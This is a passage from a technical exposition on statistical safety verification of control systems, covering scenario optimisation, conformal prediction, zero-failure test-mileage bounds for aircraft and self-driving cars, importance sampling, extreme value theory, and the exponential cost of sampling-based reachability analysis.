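*Scenario optimisation* uses every run for the fit. It looks for the smallest set of a chosen form that contains all the runs, then judges from the solution itself how well the set will hold up. Dietrich, Devonport and Arcak (2024), in *Nonconvex Scenario Optimization for Data-Driven Reachability*, do this by counting the *support scenarios*, the runs whose removal would change the solution. If a few runs determine the set and the other thousands fit inside it anyway, new runs will probably fit too. With $s$ support scenarios among $N$ runs, the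 bound is

$$\varepsilon(s) = 1 - \left( \frac{\delta}{N \binom{N}{s}} \right)^{1/(N-s)}.$$

This is called *wait-and-judge* because nobody knows $s$ until the optimisation finishes. Finding $s$ generally requires removing each run in turn and solving the problem again. On the same quadrotor with 3,000 runs, that took 5.5 hours and gave $\varepsilon = 0.051$, which by the formula means 22 support scenarios. The held-out method gave a bound less than half as large in under a minute.

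Wait-and-judge can be quick if the set has a simple enough form. In the 2024 work, Dietrich and colleagues also covered a two-variable oscillator's state space with a 20 by 20 grid and kept every cell that contained a run. The first run in each occupied cell is a support scenario, so the program only has to count the occupied cells. With 1,000 runs, it found 67 occupied cells and finished in 1.7 seconds, but the bound was a poor 0.25 because there were so many support scenarios.

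In a simulator, where another 2,000 runs take seconds, the held-out method is the obvious choice. Wait-and-judge makes more sense when every run is a real flight and the engineers can't spare any for a separate test. Wait-and-judge also guarantees that the set contains all the runs seen so far, whereas a held-out test may turn up exceptions. In one of the 2025 examples, Dietrich and colleagues fitted a tube to 1,500 trajectories of a simple linear system. Of 1,500 new trajectories, 138 left the tube at some point, which gave a bound of 0.144.

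Fitting a set to the runs also makes the result depend on dimension again. Suppose the set is the smallest box around the runs. In $n$ dimensions it has $2n$ faces, and typically a different run touches each one. After 1,000 runs, the expected probability that the next run falls outside the box is at most $2n/1001$. That is 2.4 percent for the twelve-state quadrotor and 14 percent for the swarm of six drones with 72 state variables. The binomial bound is valid in both cases, but it will probably be much worse for the swarm. Dimension has no effect only when the runs check a claim that was fixed beforehand.

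### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a measurement from each run, called a *score*, instead of a yes-or-no result. For the quadrotor, the score could be the distance between its altitude at $t = 5$ and the altitude that a simple model predicted. The method finds a threshold that the next run's score will stay below with a chosen probability $1 - \alpha$.

The rule is to sort the scores of $N$ calibration runs and take the one at position

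$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

counting from the smallest. With 99 runs and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is the 95th. If the 95th smallest error is 4 centimetres, the next flight's error will be at most 4 centimetres with a probability of at least 95 percent. The proof takes one step. If the 99 old runs and the new one are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 95 in 100 chance of being among the lowest 95. Neither the shape of the distribution nor the quality of the prediction model matters. A bad model just gives a large threshold.

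This guarantee is *marginal*, which means that the 95 percent is an average over the calibration runs and the new run. Engineers have only one calibration set, and its threshold may be too low. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, give the distribution of the true coverage for a fixed calibration set, which is a Beta distribution with parameters $N + 1 - l$ and $l$, where $l = \lfloor (N+1)\alpha \rfloor$. For 99 runs and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is Beta(95, 5), which has a mean of 95 percent, but about one calibration set in ten gives a threshold that more than 8 percent of future runs will exceed.

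A safety argument with a confidence parameter therefore needs a higher threshold than the marginal rule gives. The engineers could go as far as using the largest of all $N$ scores. The Beta distribution then gives a chance of $(1-\varepsilon)^N$ that more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of future runs will exceed it, which is the same as the zero-failure calculation. Conformal prediction doesn't get more information out of the runs than the binomial bound does. It is a convenient way to turn errors into a region, and it offers a weaker guarantee when coverage on average is enough.

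Tabbara and colleagues apply conformal prediction to a safety filter with a learned value function, which has no error bound. They first measure how much the function overestimates safety on the calibration states, then subtract the appropriate quantile of these errors before deciding when the safe controller should take over. The resulting guarantee applies to one state at a time. If each of the quadrotor's 50 updates had a 1 percent chance of exceeding its threshold, the chance of at least one miss during the flight could be as high as 50 percent. Changing when the filter intervenes also changes which states the system visits, so the new states may not be exchangeable with the calibration states. They therefore calibrate a second time on complete trajectories of the finished system, using the smallest safety margin along each trajectory as its score.

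### A billion hours without a failure

The bounds so far have been around one failure in a hundred or a thousand runs, which is far too high for an aircraft. For a failure rate per hour, the zero-failure bound becomes $\ln(1/\delta)$ divided by the number of hours tested without a failure. Showing a rate below $10^{-9}$ per hour with 95 percent confidence therefore takes $3 \times 10^9$ failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

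Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument about flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used a requirement ten times as strict, a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour mission, and calculated the average time to see a single failure. It would be 1.14 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

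They also examined whether a record of steady repairs could stand in for testing. In one experiment, the failure probability of a program fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. On a line fitted to the logarithms, each repair makes failures about four times rarer. For a controller that handles ten inputs a second, the requirement is $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$ per input, which the line reaches after 23 repairs. But the 23rd bug would be so rare that finding it would take 340,000 years on average. This estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that a trend over six bugs continues for another seventeen.

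Simulation has made test runs of this length more practical since 1993. Shen and Chou's comparison runs for the ten-joint robot arm covered 100,000 seconds of motion in 1.09 seconds. At that speed, three billion hours would take less than four years on one machine, or a day and a half on a thousand. A simulator with traffic and camera images would be far slower, but the bigger difficulty is that the result would apply to the simulator rather than the real system. The simulator would have to be accurate about events that happen once in a billion hours, and running it for longer cannot check that.

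In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are reliable. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives their answer as 275 million failure-free miles at 95 percent confidence, for a human benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This is the zero-failure bound again, $\ln 20$ divided by $1.09 \times 10^{-8}$. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles, according to a statement by Paddock quoted in Fortune (2016).

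Showing that a car is better than human drivers takes much longer, because a car that is only somewhat better will still have fatal crashes, and testers must distinguish two similar rates. If the car's true rate is 20 percent below the human rate, then over a distance in which human drivers would cause $m$ deaths, it causes about $0.8m$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8m}$. The gap of $0.2m$ exceeds 1.645 standard deviations only once $m$ reaches about 54, which takes five billion miles. Even then, the car has only about a 50 percent chance of passing the test.

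*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) attributes the same five billion miles to RAND, the institute where Kalra and Paddock worked. It also lists Mobileye's estimate of 30 billion miles for a 99.9 percent improvement and Volvo's of five billion for 50 percent. The estimates evidently rest on different standards of proof, since the calculation above gives only about 500 million miles for a 50 percent improvement. The 2020 study objects that all three use the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The inaccuracy matters little with 40 or 50 deaths, but with none, a naive Gaussian interval has zero width and seems to prove that the car is perfectly safe.

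*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a reply on a system-safety mailing list, objects that nobody puts a car on the road knowing nothing about it, and proposes asking how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had. Suppose, hypothetically, that they are 90 percent sure a design has practically eliminated fatal crashes, and give a 10 percent chance that it is only as good as a human driver. After 100 million miles without a death, the 10 percent falls to 3.6 percent, and after 275 million it falls to about 0.6 percent. This approach needs far fewer miles to reach the same confidence, but the conclusion now depends on the initial 90 percent, which somebody has to justify by other means.

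### What 271 million driverless miles can settle

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock had called for. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. The counts below follow from its published reductions, and the last column gives the highest average count compatible with the record at 95 percent confidence.

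| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Upper limit for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 207 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 97 |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 8 |

Chance cannot explain these differences. Even for serious injuries, where there are only three cases, the upper limit is a seventh of the human figure. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an analysis by the American road-safety institute IIHS, covers an earlier 50 million driverless miles and reports a difference in the same direction.

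It is unclear how comparable the two sets of figures are. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. It makes no such correction for serious injuries, which if anything favours the human drivers. On the other hand, Waymo counts a crash as serious only if it has obtained a police report confirming this, and marks cases without a report as unknown. If two or three of those cases were serious, the count of three would roughly double, but the gap would remain large.

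Waymo's record of 271.3 million miles does not establish whether its cars kill fewer people. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), a report by the US road-safety regulator, puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, or about three deaths over Waymo's distance. If Waymo had no deaths, the 95 percent upper limit on its rate would also be 1.10, and a single death would raise that limit to 1.75. The regulator's latest figure, for the first half of 2026, is 1.02 (NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities in First Half*). To bring the upper limit down to that rate, Waymo would need 294 million miles without a death.

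Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, and says it has not driven enough for a statistically significant result on them. It also advises against comparisons with a national average, which mixes city streets with freeways and country roads. So these calculations show only the scale of the problem. If the cars actually cause 80 percent fewer deaths than the 2025 average, Waymo would need about 600 million miles for an 85 percent chance of showing that their rate is below that average. When Waymo announced the new figures in September 2026, it called the data "unequivocal", which is fair for injuries but would not be for deaths.

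Dividing the record into smaller categories also leaves little data in each. Waymo's cars were in nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with 13 expected from human drivers, and this difference is not statistically significant. The totals pool many versions of the software too. Strictly, the i.i.d. assumption holds only for one fixed system, so a new release starts with no miles of its own. Waymo pools the miles because splitting them would weaken the statistics, and relies on a separate safety review to approve each release.

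### Looking for failures on purpose

Most test miles are uneventful, so testers can save runs by concentrating on dangerous situations. Waymo did this by reconstructing fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulating its own system in their place. The system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. But these crashes cover only situations in which humans failed, and a driverless car may fail in others.

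*Importance sampling* turns such a concentrated search into an estimate of the failure probability. The testers draw $N$ runs from a distribution $q$ that makes failures more common than under the real distribution $\mu$, and correct for this by weighting each run by $\mu/q$. The estimate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by $N$.

The hypothetical quadrotor fails only if all six free variables start in the top tenth of their ranges, which has a probability of one in a million. If the testers change the sampling distribution so that each variable lands in its top tenth half the time, one run in 64 fails, and each failure has a weight of $0.2^6 = 0.000064$. A thousand runs then produce about 16 failures and an estimate close to $10^{-6}$, give or take 25 percent. Plain sampling would need about 16 million runs for the same precision.

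This works because the testers knew which region to sample. Suppose the drone also fails if all six variables start in the lowest fifth of their ranges. That is 64 times as likely as the first failure, so the true failure probability is $6.5 \times 10^{-5}$. But the new distribution rarely draws low values, and a thousand runs have only a 0.2 percent chance of hitting the second region. In nearly every experiment, the testers will see about 16 failures, calculate a small error, and report a risk 65 times too low. The method is still unbiased, because the rare run that lands in the second region has a weight of 34 and produces an estimate that is far too high, but this doesn't help someone who performs the experiment once.

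A partial remedy is to draw some of the runs from the original distribution. With 100,000 ordinary runs, the chance that at least one reaches the second region is 99.8 percent. If none of the ordinary runs fail, the zero-failure bound applies to them regardless of the results of the special runs. However, this bound is only as tight as the number of ordinary runs allows.

*Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most likely way a system can fail. A learning algorithm or tree search chooses the disturbances, such as gusts or a pedestrian's movements, and earns a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for using improbable disturbances. Suppose a drone hits the ceiling if four successive gusts add up to four standard deviations. If the gusts are independent and normally distributed, four gusts of one standard deviation each are about 400 times as likely as one of four standard deviations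 and three of zero. The search should therefore settle on a run of moderate gusts, which a tester might never have thought to try.

The search produces a concrete failure that engineers can replay and repair. It doesn't produce a failure probability, since many slightly different gusts may cause the same crash and other kinds of crash may exist. A search that finds nothing gives no bound on that probability either, because its runs are not independent draws from $\mu$. Engineers can conclude from an empty search that the system is safe only if they assume the algorithm would have found a failure if there were one. Importance sampling with a distribution designed from the failures the search found still relies on this assumption, because the weighted runs concentrate on those same failures.

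*Extreme value theory* extrapolates from the worst results seen to worse, unseen ones. If many independent samples are split into large blocks, the largest values from each block approximately follow one of three families of distributions, one of which has a finite upper limit. If that family applies, fitting it to these maxima gives an estimate of the upper limit, which is the worst possible value.

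Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026), in *SCORE*, use this to check that a system comes to rest from every state in a region. They must show that an energy-like function of the state decreases everywhere in the region outside a small neighbourhood of the resting point, which a separate analysis covers. They therefore bound the function's largest rate of change, which must be negative. The algorithm starts many searches at random points, moves each one towards higher rates of change with some added noise, and records the highest value in each block. It then fits a distribution to these maxima with location $\mu_0$, scale $\sigma$ and shape $\xi$, whose upper end is at $\mu_0 - \sigma/\xi$ when $\xi$ is negative. It resamples the maxima to get an upper confidence limit for that end, and accepts the region if the limit is below zero.

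Within ten minutes, SCORE accepted a system with 500 state variables at a nominal confidence of 99.99 percent, while the best exact method in the comparison handled at most 20 variables. But the 500-variable system was linear, so an ordinary eigenvalue calculation could have answered the same question almost immediately. The test shows that the procedure runs at that size, but it provides little evidence about whether its answers would be right for a nonlinear system. On a nonlinear problem with two variables, SCORE certified 83 percent of the true region, compared with 95 percent for an exact method using the same energy function.

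The theory gives a reason for caution in high dimensions, where a small error in the fitted shape $\xi$ can greatly change the estimated upper end. For a smooth peak inside the region, the proof implies $\xi = -2/n$, where $n$ is the number of variables. The upper end lies one scale unit $\sigma$ above $\mu_0$ with two variables and 250 units above it with 500, where $\xi$ is $-0.004$. A fit that gave $-0.008$ instead would halve that distance, although the shape of the curve would barely differ.

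Zanotta and colleagues explicitly assume that the highest point is an isolated peak and not a plateau, that the blocks are large enough, and that the searches run long enough to sample the region in the right proportions. They have no proof of the last condition, so they call the result a conditional certificate. They also check how well the fitted distribution matches the maxima, but a good match doesn't show that the searches reached every peak. If every search climbs a peak with a height of $-0.2$ and misses another with a height of $+0.1$, the maxima may fit the theory perfectly, but the estimated worst case will be about $-0.2$ and SCORE will accept an unsafe region.

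Starting more searches at random points makes such a miss less likely, but the number needed can grow rapidly with dimension. Suppose the search region is a ball, and a search finds the higher peak only if it starts inside a smaller ball half as wide. In two dimensions, one random start in four finds the peak on average. In twelve dimensions, one in 4,096 does, and in 500 dimensions, about one in $10^{150}$.

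## What sampling can say about the worst case

A bound on the violation probability limits how often runs fail, but not how badly. With further assumptions, sampling can also show that no allowed starting state leads far outside the tested range. The number of runs this takes grows exponentially with the number of uncertain variables, much as the number of points on a grid does.

### A rare miss can be a large one

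The hypothetical quadrotor fails only from one corner of its start box, which a uniform draw hits once in a million. Suppose it falls to the ground when it starts in that corner, and otherwise ends at an altitude between 0.97 and 1.03 metres. Ten thousand test runs will very probably all end in that range. If the testers report $[0.97, 1.03]$ as the reachable altitudes, their estimate has a violation probability of one in a million, but the quadrotor can still reach altitude 0, which is 0.97 metres below the estimated range.

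The *Hausdorff distance* measures errors of this kind. For a reachable set $R$ and an estimate $\hat R$, it is

$$d_H(R, \hat R) = \max\Big\{ \max_{x \in R} \mathrm{dist}(x, \hat R),\ \max_{y \in \hat R} \mathrm{dist}(y, R) \Big\}.$$

The first term is large if the estimate misses a distant part of the reachable set. The second is large if the estimate includes states far from any reachable state, which leads to false alarms.

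In *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (July 2026), Liu, Tabbara and colleagues ask how many runs it takes to make this distance small. They extended that paper in *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (October 2026). Both papers start from the same observation. If a reachable state lies more than $r$ from the estimate, the ball of radius $r$ around that state lies entirely outside the estimate, so the violation probability is at least the probability of that ball. So if every ball of radius $r$ around a reachable state has a probability of at least $q$, an estimate with a violation probability below $q$ cannot miss any reachable state by more than $r$. The hard part is finding a $q$ that holds for every such ball, which requires assumptions about the system.

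### How far outside a rare run can end

The usual assumption is that the outcome of a run has a Lipschitz constant, as was assumed for the camera controller. Let $h(x)$ be the distance by which the run from start $x$ breaks the claim, with $h(x) \le 0$ if the run is safe. If $h$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, then $|h(x) - h(y)| \le L\,\|x - y\|$ for any two starts $x$ and $y$. Since $h$ can't jump between nearby starts, the starts around that of a very bad run also lead to bad runs.

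Dietrich and colleagues calculate how little this helps. Suppose the starts come uniformly from a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, and $h$ is positive with probability $\varepsilon$. Consider a function with a single peak of height $a$ at the centre, falling away as steeply as $L$ allows:

$$h(x) = a - L\,\|x\|.$$

It is positive only within a distance $a/L$ of the centre. Volume in $d$ dimensions grows with the $d$-th power of the radius, so a random start lands in that region with probability $(a/L)^d$. Setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ gives

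$$a = L\,\varepsilon^{1/d}.$$

| Dimensions $d$ | Height of the peak if $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ | $\varepsilon$ that limits the peak to $0.1L$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.001L$ | $10^{-2}$ |
| 6 | $0.1L$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| 12 | $0.32L$ | $10^{-12}$ |
| 72 | $0.83L$ | $10^{-72}$ |

A violation probability of one in a million almost rules out a serious failure in two dimensions, but in twelve it still allows a peak nearly a third as high as the largest change that $L$ permits between the centre and the edge of the ball. Since $N$ runs without a violation give an $\varepsilon$ of roughly $1/N$, limiting the peak to a height $\gamma$ takes at least about $(L/\gamma)^d$ runs.

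Suppose that moving the quadrotor's start from the centre of such a ball to its edge changes the final altitude by at most half a metre. With six free variables and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the quadrotor could still end 5 centimetres outside its goal band. With all twelve variables free, it could end 16 centimetres outside, more than the width of the band. Disturbances also count towards $d$, so sampling a new gust at each of the 50 controller updates would add 50 dimensions.

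### Choosing the starts deliberately

Testers who know $L$ can spread the starts evenly over the start set instead of drawing them at random, and use $L$ to bound the result between them. Dietrich and colleagues call this "sample and cover". With $k$ evenly spaced values for each of the quadrotor's six free variables, every allowed start is within $0.4\sqrt{6}/k$ of a tested one. If the final altitude changes by at most 1 metre per unit of distance in the start box, $k = 20$ is enough to know the final altitude from every start to within 5 centimetres with certainty.

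This requires $20^6$ (64 million) runs, which would take about an hour at the speed of Shen and Chou's robot-arm simulations. If all twelve variables were free, the same precision would require $28^{12}$ (about $2 \times 10^{17}$) runs, which would take about 400,000 years.

Choosing the starts more cleverly cannot remove the exponent. Suppose $N$ runs from the unit ball have all returned $h = 0$. Balls of radius $\gamma/L$ around the tested starts cover at most a fraction $N(\gamma/L)^d$ of the volume. If $N$ is smaller than $(L/\gamma)^d$, some start lies outside all of these balls, and $h$ could have a peak of height $\gamma$ there without changing any of the results. Choosing each start based on the earlier results doesn't help, because those results were all the same.

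This classical result about optimisation without derivatives gives the same count, $(L/\gamma)^d$, as the calculation for random runs. Dietrich and colleagues conclude that removing only the violation probability $\varepsilon$ from a claim takes about as many runs, and as much knowledge of the system, as removing both $\varepsilon$ and the confidence parameter $\delta$.

The testers need to know an upper bound on $L$, which the runs can't supply. Suppose $h$ is flat except for one narrow peak. If no run starts near the peak, the testers see neither the failure nor the steep slope that would have warned them. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) points out that, in general, an incomplete sample can give a lower confidence bound on a Lipschitz constant but not an upper bound. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019)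 works out how many random samples it takes to overestimate the constant in the worst case, and the dimension appears in the exponent of that number too.

People often use sampled slopes anyway. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) suggests estimating the closed loop's Lipschitz constant from many pairs of states, and acknowledges that this gives a lower bound. Readers should treat a safety result that relies on such an estimate as statistical, even if every later step is exact. A neural network's weights give a valid upper bound, but Liu and colleagues note that it can be loose and take a lot of computation.

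### Convex hulls of endpoints

Testers can estimate the whole reachable set from the states in which the runs end, instead of checking one number per run. In *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis*, Lew and Pavone (2020) use the *convex hull* of these endpoints, the smallest convex set that contains them all. They prove that the estimate converges to the convex hull of the true reachable set as the number of runs grows, but after any finite number of runs the estimate is usually too small.

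Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*, therefore add padding of width $r$ on all sides. They cover the boundary of the start set with $D$ balls of radius $r/(2L)$, where $L$ is now a Lipschitz constant for the map from starts to endpoints. If a random start lands in any given ball with probability at least $\Lambda$, the chance that $N$ runs leave some ball empty is at most

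$$\delta = D\,(1 - \Lambda)^N.$$

If every ball contains a tested start, then every boundary start is within $r/L$ of a tested start. Its endpoint is therefore within $r$ of a sampled endpoint and lies inside the padded hull.

In their example, a small neural network controls a system with two state variables, and 1,400 runs are enough for $r = 0.02$, $L = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-4}$. The formula gives the same number for a square start set with sides of 0.5. A hundred balls of radius 0.01 cover the square's perimeter, and each start has a one percent chance of landing in any given ball. The probability that at least one ball receives no start is therefore at most $100 \times 0.99^{1400}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-5}$. For a six-dimensional box with the same sides, the formula requires about $10^{11}$ runs.

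Sampling only the boundary of the start set works if the outermost final states are reached from that boundary. This is true for an ordinary differential equation with a full-dimensional start set, because its flow can be run backward. Lew and colleagues state their theorem for any Lipschitz map, but it can fail when the map folds the start set. For $f(x) = 1 - x^2$ on $[-1, 1]$, both boundary points map to 0, while the midpoint maps to 1. A controller that holds its command between updates can cause such folding, so sampling the interior as well is safer for a digital controller.

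The hull also fills every gap in the reachable set. If a drone passes a pole on the left from some starts and on the right from others, the hull contains the pole even though the drone never hits it. Reißig (2007), in *Convexity of reachable sets of nonlinear ordinary differential equations*, proves that the reachable set from a small enough ball of starts is convex, and derives a sufficient radius from the equations. Within that radius, the hull contains only states the system can reach. But covering a large start set takes many such balls, and their number again grows exponentially with dimension.

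### The cost of recovering the true shape

Liu and colleagues want to estimate the reachable set itself, including its gaps, to within a Hausdorff distance $r$. Their October result has these ingredients:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $n$ | number of state variables |
| $R$ | radius of a ball with the same volume as the start set |
| $\kappa$ | smallest share of a small ball, centred anywhere in the start set, that lies inside the set |
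| $\rho$ | lowest sampling density in the start set, relative to uniform sampling |
| $\mu$ | one-sided Lipschitz constant of the dynamics |
| $T$ | horizon |
| $\delta$ | allowed chance that the estimate is off by more than $r$ |

The constant $\kappa$ accounts for sharp corners, which contain little volume, so few sampled starts land near their tips. It is close to 1/2 at the smooth edge of a disc, 1/4 at the corner of a square, 1/24 at the tip of a 15-degree spike and $2^{-n}$ at the corner of an $n$-dimensional box. The July paper required every point of the start set to lie in a ball of fixed size inside the set, which ruled out boxes.

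Uniform sampling has $\rho = 1$. If the density falls to zero at the edge of the start set, $\rho$ is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee. Liu and colleagues tested this in July by drawing starts from a disc and stretching it along one axis. With a million uniform starts, a polynomial-based estimator had an error of about 0.007. When the density fell to zero at the edge as the fourth power of the distance from it, the error was 0.18. Both distributions can produce starts arbitrarily close to every point of the disc, but a distribution with this property can still leave large parts of the boundary unexplored.

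The *one-sided Lipschitz constant* $\mu$ bounds how fast neighbouring trajectories move apart. For dynamics $\dot x = F(x)$, it satisfies

$$(F(x) - F(y)) \cdot (x - y) \le \mu\,\|x - y\|^2,$$

and two trajectories that start a distance $s$ apart are then at most $e^{\mu T}s$ apart at time $T$. The July paper used an ordinary Lipschitz constant $L$ for $F$, which gives $e^{LT}$. An ordinary constant can't be negative, so it treats a system that pulls trajectories together as if it might drive them apart. The rotation that caused the wrapping effect has $L = 1$ and $\mu = 0$. Over a full turn, $L$ allows distances to grow 535-fold, while $\mu$ correctly shows that they don't grow at all.

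Liu and colleagues measured the difference on three planar systems with $L \approx 4$. Over two seconds, the estimation error grew 2.7-fold for $\mu = 0.5$, stayed the same for $\mu = 0$, and fell to 13 percent of its initial value for $\mu = -1$. The bound based on $L$ allowed growth of about 3,000-fold or more in all three cases.

With these assumptions, a ball of radius $r/2$ around any reachable state receives a run with probability at least

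$$q = \rho\kappa\left(\frac{r}{2e^{\mu T}R}\right)^{n},$$

provided $r$ is small enough. If $M$ such balls cover the reachable set, the chance that $N$ runs leave any of them empty is at most $Me^{-qN}$. It is therefore enough to have

$$N \ge \frac{1}{\rho\kappa}\left(\frac{2e^{\mu T}R}{r}\right)^{n}\left[\ln M + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right].$$

The endpoints alone are then an accurate estimate, since every reachable state has one within $r$ and every endpoint is itself reachable.

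Liu and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which applies to every method that sees only i.i.d. endpoints. In two or more dimensions, if $r < e^{\mu T}R/16$ and $\kappa$ is small enough ($2^{-n}$ always is), then with fewer than

$$N_{\text{lb}} = \frac{1}{2\rho\kappa}\left(\frac{e^{\mu T}R}{2r}\right)^{n}\ln\frac{1}{2\delta}$$

runs, there is a problem satisfying the assumptions on which the method fails with probability greater than $\delta$. A bound of this type, which holds for the best method on its worst problem, is a *minimax* lower bound.

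Suppose the tolerance is a twentieth of the start set's radius ($R/r = 20$), trajectories don't spread ($\mu T = 0$), the sampling is uniform ($\rho = 1$), the corners are those of a box ($\kappa = 2^{-n}$), and $\delta = 0.05$. In two dimensions, the lower bound is $2 \times 10^2 \times \ln 10$, or about 460 runs.

| Dimensions $n$ | Runs below which every method can fail | Runs that are always enough |
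|---|---|---|
| 2 | 460 | 84,000 |
| 6 | $7 \times 10^{7}$ | $9 \times 10^{12}$ |
| 12 | $5 \times 10^{15}$ | $4 \times 10^{24}$ |

For comparison, about 3,000 runs without a violation are enough to show, at the same confidence, that the violation probability is below 0.001 in any number of dimensions. If trajectories spread by a factor of two over the horizon, the lower bound in twelve dimensions rises by a factor of 4,096. The two columns differ by a factor of nearly a billion in twelve dimensions, so they establish exponential growth, but an engineer can't tell from them how many runs a good method would need.

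### Two start sets with the same data

The proof of the lower bound uses two almost identical start sets. Each is a ball with one pointed tip, on the left in one set and on the right in the other. The dynamics are the same for both and scale all distances by $e^{\mu T}$. The tips are just large enough for the two reachable sets to be more than $2r$ apart, so no estimate can be within $r$ of both.

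A run reveals which set is the true one only if it starts in the tip that the other set lacks. This happens with a probability of about

$$p = \rho\kappa\left(\frac{2r}{e^{\mu T}R}\right)^{n}.$$

If none of the $N$ runs starts there, the data have the same distribution in both cases, so no method can tell the two sets apart. Any method is therefore wrong on at least one of them with probability at least $\tfrac12(1-p)^N$. This probability stays above $\delta$ until $N$ reaches roughly $\ln(1/2\delta)/(2p)$, which is the lower bound on the number of runs. In the twelve-dimensional example, $p$ is about $2.4 \times 10^{-16}$. The July proof has the same structure, but uses a ball with a hole on either the left or the right.

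The lower bound concerns accuracy in both directions, including the avoidance of false alarms, which limits what it implies for safety. An estimate that included both tips would contain the true reachable set in either case, so it would be safe to use. The theorem still counts it as a failure because it extends more than $r$ beyond the true set.

The two problems differ only in their start sets, and testers normally know the start set because they chose it. So the theorem better describes an analyst who has a log of final states but no record of where the runs began. For testers who know the start set but not the dynamics, the relevant limit is the $(L/\gamma)^d$ bound of Dietrich and colleagues, which has the same kind of exponent and also covers starts chosen one after another.

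### What contraction saves

If the dynamics pull trajectories together, a fixed tolerance at the end corresponds to a much looser tolerance at the start. Liu and colleagues tested this on a planar system that rotates and shrinks every set, with $\mu = -1$ and a square start set of area $\pi$. Bringing the error below 0.03 in 95 percent of trials took about 30,000 runs at $T = 0$, about 100 at $T = 2.75$, and only one from $T = 4.33$ onward. By $T = 2.75$, distances have shrunk about 16-fold and areas about 245-fold, which accounts for nearly all of the drop from 30,000 runs to 100.

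The number of runs falls less when the start set is in several separate pieces. With nine small squares far apart, it fell to 45 and stayed there from $T = 3.25$ to $T = 5$. For most of that period, a single run covered the whole square it started in but none of the others, so the testers needed at least one run from each square. If a run is equally likely to start in any of the nine, 44 runs have a 95 percent chance of including every square. A drone that may take off from any of nine separate pads poses the same problem, however stable its controller is.

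### Robot arms and adversarial sampling

Liu and colleagues also simulated robot arms with two, three and four links for one second. The state is the joint angles and velocities, which gives four, six or eight variables, each starting within ±0.1. They estimated the reachable set as the convex hull of up to 3,000 endpoints and measured how far it fell short of 2,000 reference endpoints. The error fell roughly as a power of the number of runs. With four variables the exponent was −0.333, so halving the error takes about 8 times as many runs ($2^{1/0.333}$).

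| State variables | Power, uniform sampling | Runs to halve the error | Power, adversarial sampling | Runs to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.333 | 8 times as many | −0.422 | 5 times as many |
| 6 | −0.253 | 15 times as many | −0.287 | 11 times as many |
| 8 | −0.216 | 25 times as many | −0.234 | 19 times as many |

These figures are much better than the worst case, in which halving the error in eight dimensions takes $2^8 = 256$ times as many runs. But the reference endpoints are themselves a random sample and may miss the extremes, and the test ignores any excess in the hull. The July paper used slightly rounded start boxes and found powers that correspond to 12, 27 and 65 times as many runs. In both experiments, sampling gets worse as the dimension rises, but the exact rates depend on the set-up.

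*Adversarial sampling*, which Lew and Pavone introduced for this purpose, uses the first endpoints to choose later starts. It computes the mean and spread of the endpoints, moves the starts in directions that should push the endpoints further out, and simulates again. In the October experiment, half of the runs were uniform and half were shifted copies of those runs. With 3,000 runs, this reduced the error by 59 percent in four dimensions, 21 percent in six and 13 percent in eight. With 2 to 100 runs, it did slightly worse than uniform sampling because half of the runs stayed close to starts already tested. The July version, which followed the original method more closely, gave steadier gains of 39, 36 and 31 percent at 3,000 runs.

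In both versions, halving the error still took more work with each added link. The shifted runs are also not independent, so they don't count towards the binomial bound.

### Methods outside the lower bound

The October lower bound doesn't cover methods that choose starts adaptively or use a model. *Convex Hulls of Reachable Sets* (2023), for example, finds the hull by solving one differential equation for each of many directions. This method can find an extreme state that random runs would almost never reach, but it needs the system's equations, and covering all directions closely takes more and more computation as the dimension grows.

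In a *monotone* system, raising any starting variable never lowers any final variable. Two runs, from the lowest and highest corners of a start box, are therefore enough to bound the endpoints of all the others, even in twelve dimensions. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) uses a related idea for barrier certificates. It divides the state space into cells and checks only each cell's highest and lowest points, which is enough to prove safety for every state in between. Somebody has to justify the monotonicity, though, and a quadrotor isn't monotone in its usual variables, because tilting further one way moves it that way and reduces its lift.

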